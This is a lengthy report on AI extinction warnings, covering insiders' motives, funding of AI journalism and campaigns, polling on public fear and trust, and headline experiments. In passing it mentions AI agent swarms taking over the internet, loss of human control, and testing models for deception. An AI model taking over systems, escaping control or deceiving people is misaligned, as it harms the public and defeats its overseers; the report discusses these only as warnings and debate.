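Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a slowdown could make them harder to overtake. Meta also gives away some of its models, and strict rules on release could end that. These interests are good reasons to check his argument carefully, just as the share sale is a reason to check Amodei's.

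Zuckerberg's conduct is also mixed. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay presumably hurt Meta, but he also used it to argue that companies could manage the risks without a general slowdown. The nonprofit groups' lawyers also quote him on the need to make sure that humanity "maintains control over superintelligence", so he opposes a slowdown more clearly than he denies the risk.

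Yann LeCun's disagreement is more fundamental, since he thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). This view now suits his interests, because he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is developing an alternative. But he said much the same while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. Contradicting his employer's strategy carried some personal risk, which supports his sincerity in the same way that the lost shares support Coxon's.

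Critics of the doom warnings also have interests, though smaller ones. Marx hosts a podcast that is sceptical of the technology industry, and sceptical listeners reward scepticism much as frightened ones reward fear. Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, which might have made him go easy on the company, but he still called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi".

### Mixed motives

People can easily promote AI and sincerely fear it at the same time, because both rest on the belief that AI will become enormously powerful. A researcher who believes this has reason both to be afraid and to think the company's shares are undervalued. When Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, he was also making a striking claim about what his industry could build.

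The question of whether Anthropic is sincere has no single answer, because a company is made up of many people. Hubinger can mean every word of a post, a recruiter can send it to applicants, and a lawyer can put a drier version into a prospectus. Self-interest can also shape one person's beliefs without any lying. An engineer who is paid very well to build AI has a strong incentive to conclude that the world needs careful people to build it.

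Some people think the motive behind these warnings hardly matters. Darren Jones, the former British Treasury minister, noted that opinions ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to suspicion of "marketing hype", and wrote that "Either way, governments must now step in", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He is right that a government can act before it settles the question of motive, but the two possibilities call for different action. A treaty on superintelligence makes sense if the danger is real, while rules on misleading investors would be a better response to hype.

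### Sincere people can be wrong

In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. The day passed without incident. His spending proved that he believed the prediction but had no bearing on whether it was true. The same is true of the shares Coxon lost, although he knows far more about AI than Fitzpatrick could have known about Judgement Day.

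Ball's sharpest criticism applies even if Coxon and Hubinger are entirely honest. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Ball complains that anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge. Ball also thinks Hubinger's 10% figure seems "plucked out of thin air".

Agreement among sincere insiders is weaker evidence of danger than it might appear. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they feared advanced AI, so it probably attracts people who already share that fear. A hundred worried employees there therefore don't amount to a hundred independent judgements, and the same would be true of relaxed employees at a company that dismissed the risk.

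A self-interested warning can also be true. A locksmith who tells a customer that her door is easy to force wants to sell her a lock, but she can check his claim by looking at the door.

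## Who pays for AI journalism and political campaigns about AI?

Foundations that fear an AI catastrophe pay for some of the reporting on AI in well-known American and British newsrooms. OpenAI also gives newsrooms money, mostly to help them use AI. The AI industry's investors and executives spend far more on elections. Much of the argument about outside funding for AI journalism concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that started in 2022.

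### How Tarbell works

Tarbell is best known for paying reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes a 12-month programme with ten weeks of training and nine months at a news outlet. Fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, and those with at least five years' experience can get up to $110,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Host outlets have included Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and NBC News.

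Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that editors at the host newsroom supervise the Tarbell fellows. Semafor, where Tani is media editor, had a Tarbell fellow of its own but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell also pays for individual stories. In June 2026 it offered freelancers and staff reporters $1,000 to $20,000 each for work on six subjects, including frontier AI companies, military AI and Chinese AI, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). A panel of journalists assesses the applications. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* page lists Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

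In October 2026 Tarbell announced a much larger programme, which will give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Tarbell gave $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the programme's priorities, which include lobbying, AI incidents and jobs but also "AI's transformative potential".

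Newton had sat on the panel that judged Tarbell's story grants, according to Creative Writing News. That was a separate programme, and Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when Newton worked with it before. But specialist AI journalism is a small field, and Newton received money from Tarbell after helping it choose whom to pay.

Media Copilot's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026) puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure can't include the fellows' pay, since paying 16 fellows even $50,000 each would cost $800,000 a year.

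### Who funds Tarbell?

Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much of its effort into preventing catastrophes. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants to Tarbell since 2022, worth just under $26 million.

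| Funder | Recorded total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | under 1% |

Published figures for Coefficient's support range from $575,000 to $23.1 million, partly because they count different things. The lowest comes from an Open Philanthropy page describing one grant to Training for Good, a charity, for the Tarbell Fellowship and the charity's own running costs. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* copies a later version of the funder's record, which describes the grant in the same words but gives the amount as $999,000 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. The two figures are almost certainly for the same grant before and after an increase, so adding them together would count the original $575,000 twice.

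The $23.1 million covers five grants. The record for Training for Good accounts for less than $1 million of it, and most of the total depends on Manifund's compilation, so the total is a better guide to the scale of the funding than to the exact amount. The database still counts $28,650 that Tarbell returned in September 2026. Tarbell gave back everything it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

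Moskovitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Both were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies that Tarbell's fellows write about. Dossier's hostile commentary *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* claims that Moskovitz's money promotes fear of AI and that Anthropic wants rules that would keep rivals out. The investment is a conflict of interest that newsrooms should take seriously, but it is not evidence that anyone has told reporters to soften their coverage of Anthropic. Tani found that some fellows had criticised the company in their stories.

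### The complaint about NBC

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they saw as an attempt to intimidate them. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. The article, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to Tarbell in 2024.

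OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC then added a note disclosing the connection. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings.

Both sides have a point. NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story helped to fund the reporter's employer, even if its share of the money was small. But whether OpenAI sent the subpoenas is a question of fact that doesn't depend on who paid the reporter.

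Funding would be harder to separate from content in an article about the likelihood of extinction. Readers can't check the forecast, so the article depends much more on which experts the reporter chose and how much space each received. Disclosing the funding is more useful in such an article because it gives readers a reason to look for the experts who were left out.

Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support and publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. Dossier complains that readers scroll past the disclosure at the end of a funded story, but its presence there weakens the charge that the funding is secret. A better criticism is that the disclosure names Tarbell but not Tarbell's own donors, whom most readers will not look up.

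### Does the money slant the coverage?

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It argued that the fellows were amplifying their funders' concerns. Its examples were mostly present harms, such as deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, and the energy use of data centres. Newsrooms covered many of the same harms without Tarbell's help, so these examples are weak evidence that the fellowship changed anything. The Examiner also acknowledged that fellows had written some positive stories.

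A proper test would compare the fellows' articles with those their colleagues in the same newsrooms wrote about AI in the same months, and the people sorting the articles would not know who wrote them. The Examiner's review made no such comparison. Even a clear difference would not show that the money had changed anyone's reporting, because reporters who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply for the fellowship. Researchers would also need to look at what the fellows wrote before they joined.

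Several Tarbell fellows have interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. He wrote on Manifund that their articles contained fewer factual errors than he was used to and that they asked critical questions about his work. His praise is useful because he could compare the articles with his own research. But he wants good coverage of AI safety, and he recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in the same review. Tarbell later returned that donation along with other money.

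Tarbell says that it never directs coverage and that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Coefficient Giving also denies any involvement in coverage decisions. Nobody quoted by the Examiner, Dossier or Tani describes a funder changing a story.

Dossier makes the stronger argument that Tarbell has editorial power before a story is written, because it decides which proposals to fund. When the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff make the final choice. Editorial independence doesn't answer this argument, since a reporter can have complete freedom over a story that exists only because a funder liked the idea.

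Outside funding can influence which subjects get covered, who gets hired and how many stories appear. The Examiner noted that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom short of money may well want an AI reporter it doesn't have to pay, even if its editors would have spent the same salary on a health reporter. Such funding doesn't make a particular article false or unfair, and readers still have to judge each article by its evidence.

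Critics can also read too much into a grant. Open Philanthropy gave The Argument, a centre-left outlet, $1 million in 2025 for journalism on economic growth and "abundance". The Examiner then listed the outlet's critical articles about AI as though the grant, which was for a different subject, might explain them.

Tani advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an outside group with strong views. He had asked a specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

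### What OpenAI gives to newsrooms

By Richard Tofel's count in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and says Anthropic has not made similar gifts. Much of OpenAI's money has passed through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, both of which have been his consulting clients.

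This money usually pays for the use of AI, while Tarbell's pays for reporting about it. Lenfest, for example, gave the San Francisco Standard $150,000 under a programme it runs with OpenAI and Microsoft. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* reported that the outlet would use the grant to develop products such as an AI-powered app and a searchable archive.

Such a grant can still affect coverage, because a newsroom that depends on an AI company for its new app has a reason to be gentle with that company, even if nobody asks it to be. Tofel suspects that OpenAI sees the gifts as marketing and hopes they might "blunt any impulses toward regulation". He wants newsrooms to name the AI company behind a grant as well as the organisation that passed it on. That standard would also suit Tarbell. He believes editors can stay independent, but warns that larger gifts make it more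 tempting to avoid offending the giver.

OpenAI also has much larger commercial arrangements with publishers. In 2024 it agreed to license articles from News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, in a deal that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million over five years. The Journal later broke the story of Jacob Coxon's resignation and reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These articles show that a large payment doesn't always prevent damaging coverage, though they don't prove that the deal has no influence.

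In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a price reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). That is several times what Tarbell has received in total. An owner can also replace the presenters or close the show, which is far more control than a funder gets from a grant.

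### Paid fellows in Congress

Private money also pays for some of the people who advise American politicians about AI. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. According to Tani, Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention towards distant catastrophes and towards rules that suited the largest companies.

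Horizon says it is nonpartisan, does not promote particular policies and does not let its funders choose fellows or direct their work. This defence is much like Tarbell's and has the same limit. A funder that pays only for fellows who specialise in AI still influences which subjects an office has the staff to pursue.

Both technology companies and the foundations that worried about them were paying for advice to legislators. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

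Disclosure is also harder in Congress than at a news outlet. NBC could add a note below its article, but the public rarely sees the private memos that fellows write to advise senators.

### Election spending

Leading the Future is the main political group campaigning against strict state rules on AI. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must not coordinate its spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Birnbaum reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had put "tens of millions of dollars" into the midterm elections by March 2026.

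The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertising often had little to do with AI. One advertisement attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that had contracts with the immigration agency ICE, although Lonsdale had co-founded the company.

We can't learn much from this kind of advertising about what voters think of AI risk, because a voter who turned against Bores may have done so over immigration. The ads could still affect AI policy by discouraging other legislators from sponsoring similar laws.

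Tofel says that OpenAI spent about as much on that primary as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it attributes to OpenAI a campaign against Bores that Leading the Future ran. Brockman's donations to that group were his own, not the company's.

The campaign for stricter AI rules also has a large donor from the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and a related committee spent money to help Bores. The election is therefore not simply a contest between the AI industry and its critics.

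### Payments to influencers

Both sides have also paid people with large online followings. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos and posts about AI's dangers. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has sponsored YouTube videos, including one by the popular science channel SciShow in 2025. On the other side, WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was paying influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat.

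Followers tend to assume that a familiar presenter is giving her own opinion, so they need to know about a sponsor's payment at least as much as newspaper readers do. This applies even though a sponsored video can be accurate and its creator may have accepted the money because she already agreed with the sponsor. SciShow named its sponsor, but American election rules do not require influencers to tell their followers when a political group has paid for a post. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, while a nonprofit such as Build American AI can usually keep them private.

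## What does the public fear, and whom does it trust?

Campaigners on both sides are addressing a public already uneasy about AI. Roughly a third of American adults appear to see human extinction from AI as a serious danger. More worry about hacking and lost jobs, and few trust the people who run AI companies. Most of the recent polls come from the United States, where several pollsters asked about extinction in the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned.

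Their results can support headlines with figures anywhere from 17% to 73%. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions.

### Concern, risk and expectation

Quinnipiac University, which polls by calling randomly generated phone numbers, asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

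The question makes it easy to express concern because it is about a feeling and contains both "could" and "potentially". People who think the danger is remote can still say they are somewhat concerned, just as nervous flyers can be concerned about a crash they don't expect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates the result as 73% who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. That is fair if "risk" includes very small risks, but then many of the unconcerned might also agree that there is one.

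The news outlet Politico and the London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk: 17% said this outcome was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

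Only 17% of Americans, not 63%, gave an answer that clearly means they expect extinction. A person who puts the chance at 10% expects humanity to survive, but could reasonably call a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying a moderate or even significant risk. Even the 17% may not expect extinction soon, because the article describes a risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity and gives no deadline like Coxon's.

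Some outlets made the result sound stronger than it was. Landymore's (2026) article about this poll was titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but someone who calls a risk moderate is not obviously terrified of it. The Blaze's headline, *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), was more accurate because "could" includes a small chance.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October about several possible consequences of AI's growth. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The gap between this and Quinnipiac's 73% two weeks earlier is much more likely to reflect the wording than a fall in fear, as people probably choose "high risk" less readily than "somewhat concerned".

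The three polls agree much better if we count only the stronger answers.

| Poll | Broadest figure | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% a significant risk or almost certain |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | – | 33% a high risk |

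The match may be partly coincidence, since being very concerned about a risk is not the same as thinking it is high. Still, "about a third" is a better estimate of the share of people who seriously fear extinction than 63% or 73%.

People's numerical estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave a percentage typically put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a few per cent. Others, who were first shown the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, typically put it at far less than one in a million. Most people have probably never had a number in mind, so they rely on hints in the question.

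How a pollster finds respondents also matters, especially for extreme answers. Roser excluded polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. Ipsos also recruits its panel at random. The Express Tribune and The Blaze say only that Public First's poll was online, so its 17% deserves more caution than the figure from ABC News.

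### Jobs and hacking come before extinction

Extinction ranked last among the AI dangers that ABC News reported. Majorities of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), causing people to lose the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%).

People rated each of these dangers separately, so the order shows which ones they think are more likely, not which they most want to prevent. Someone could reasonably think extinction is much less likely than job losses and still care more about preventing it.

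Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Most Americans therefore did not rank Evan Hubinger's main fear, a loss of control over AI, first. But in another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both results can be right, because people who worry about both dangers still have to pick one when asked which is worse.

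Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. Its spring 2026 survey ranked AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) summarised this as Americans being more afraid of AI than of climate change. Those two fears did rank above climate change, but AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked just below it.

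Marketplace also reported that fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time. At least part of that rise probably comes from new questions, since AI has more chances to rank highly when a survey asks about it in more ways. The AI entry in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) was about jobs, and 49.2% of people were afraid or very afraid of it.

Fear about jobs grew before the extinction warnings of September. Birnbaum reported that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. In the same poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By late September, after weeks of news coverage about extinction, that figure was 53%, a change too small to mean much.

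The result also depends on which answers a poll offers. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Roser reports that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. ABC News offered no middle option, and 57% said AI was bad for society while 42% said it was good. A journalist could use the first poll to argue that few people are enthusiastic about AI, and the second to argue that the country is fairly divided.

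YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose all the words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Many people evidently have reservations that a question about fear alone would not measure.

### Slowing down or stopping

Support for pausing AI also seems to depend on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% of people preferred to pause AI development because today's AI is "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue for the sake of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably choose a slowdown if the poll offered it.

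The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few people would probably argue the opposite, so that figure reveals less than it seems to.

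Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose careful development, although they agreed much less about who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

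None of these answers shows how much people would give up. A voter can support slower development in a poll and then choose a candidate for unrelated reasons.

### Party, ideology and age

In the United States, liberals and conservatives used to be about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were worried in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

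Other polls also show a gap, though its size varies with the question.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, October) | 40% | 24% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% |

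The second row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reported an 18–21 September poll for The Economist. Independents fell between the parties, at 45%.

Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were equally likely to think it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, at 17% of each group, according to The Blaze's breakdown of the Politico poll. The main difference was in the next category, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters calling the risk significant.

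Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their trust in AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident. Overall confidence stayed at about 46% despite these shifts.

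Republicans and Democrats may differ in their trust of AI because they follow their party's leaders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wants American companies to develop it quickly, which gives Republicans a political reason to trust AI and Democrats one to distrust it. These polls didn't test that explanation, though. The parties are also much closer on policy than on trust. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

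Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults, even though they are often more familiar with it. ABC News reports that 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 or over. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had improved for two years but worsened in 2026, especially among young adults. Even among daily users, 48% were worried about AI in the Rutgers survey. The Chapman survey found less worry among heavy users, but people who already like AI probably use it more.

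### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so US polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Pew surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50% in the United States and Italy but only 16% in South Korea.

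A country's income may matter too. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies said they were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in poorer countries may see more to gain from AI. But online surveys in those countries tend to reach people who are richer and better educated than average, which could also explain some of the difference.

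Both surveys are about AI in general, so they cannot show whether South Koreans fear extinction less than Americans do. They also took place more than a year before Coxon resigned.

### Whom do people trust?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% felt this way, with 45% trusting them not at all and 29% "not so much". Another 21% trusted them somewhat and 3% a lot. In November 2026 Pew asked about technology leaders more generally, and 33% of adults had confidence in them, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Pew Research Center, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026).

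Even so, about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders in general but think they are sincere about this danger. That is reasonable, because an executive who sincerely fears extinction may still have poor judgement or put profits before public safety.

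Politicians do little better. ABC News found that 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job, and the parties were almost level. Both polls put approval of Trump's handling of AI at about 30%. Confidence in the federal government is also low in general. In September 2025, Pew found that only 17% of Americans trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time.

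Trust in the news media is also low. Gallup found in September 2025 that 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Most people therefore hear about AI extinction from companies and politicians they distrust, through news outlets they also distrust.

Scientists are much more widely trusted than government or the media. In October 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The questions about government and the media were different, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for wording alone to explain. Trust in scientists is less helpful with AI than it might be, because leading scientists disagree about the danger and many of them work for AI companies. A poll about "scientists"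 also doesn't measure whether people would think of Hubinger as a scientist or as an Anthropic employee.

People outside the United States may trust their own governments more. In Pew's 25-country survey, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most leading AI developers are therefore based in the two countries, the United States and China, that people elsewhere trust less to regulate AI.

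### Experts are more hopeful than the public

For an April 2025 report, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The public was much more likely than the experts to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64% compared with 39%). But similar shares of the public (66%) and the experts (70%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

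The public's views on AI shouldn't be put down to ignorance alone. Experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it, and many earn a good living from it. They are less likely than a truck driver or a call-centre worker to lose their jobs to it soon.

The comparison is also poor evidence of what experts think about the risk of extinction. An expert who thinks AI will probably be good for the country can still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Pew would count her as an optimist.

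## Does media coverage change what people fear and whom they trust?

Headlines about AI catastrophe make people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause one, at least when researchers ask them in the same survey. Experiments have found no consistent sign that such headlines make people care less about the harms AI is causing now. There is little direct evidence on whether coverage changes whom people trust.

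A warning could have any combination of these effects. For example, an article about Jacob Coxon might leave a reader more afraid of extinction, just as worried about deepfakes as before, and less inclined to believe anyone at Anthropic.

Ordinary surveys can't easily show whether media coverage changes people's fears or trust, because people choose what they read, and someone who already fears AI may click on more frightening stories. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what people read, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the reading. Only 12.4% of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments. The studies also rarely included questions about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, although most warnings of catastrophe concern systems at least that capable.

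### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from harms that are already happening. In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They thought serious discussion of actual risks was constructive and frightening stories about existential risk were not. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it.

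That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, complained more specifically that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention away from the existing ones.

People have limited attention and tend to notice what others are already talking about, so a vivid story can keep getting more attention than a duller one, such as a hiring program that quietly rejects qualified applicants. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't necessarily make it the greatest risk.

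Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

In another version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment that distract people from current harms. Swoboda and colleagues question each step. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings added to the hype, people could still pay attention to current harms.

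Versions of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms differ over who gets distracted. A voter might worry less about biased algorithms, a foundation might move its grants, a legislature might neglect bills on immediate harms, or an editor might assign her only AI reporter to cover existential risk instead. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether individuals become less concerned about those harms, but not whether grants, laws or news coverage change.

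### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's were about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

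Participants then rated various outcomes. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it occurred. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group.

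| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
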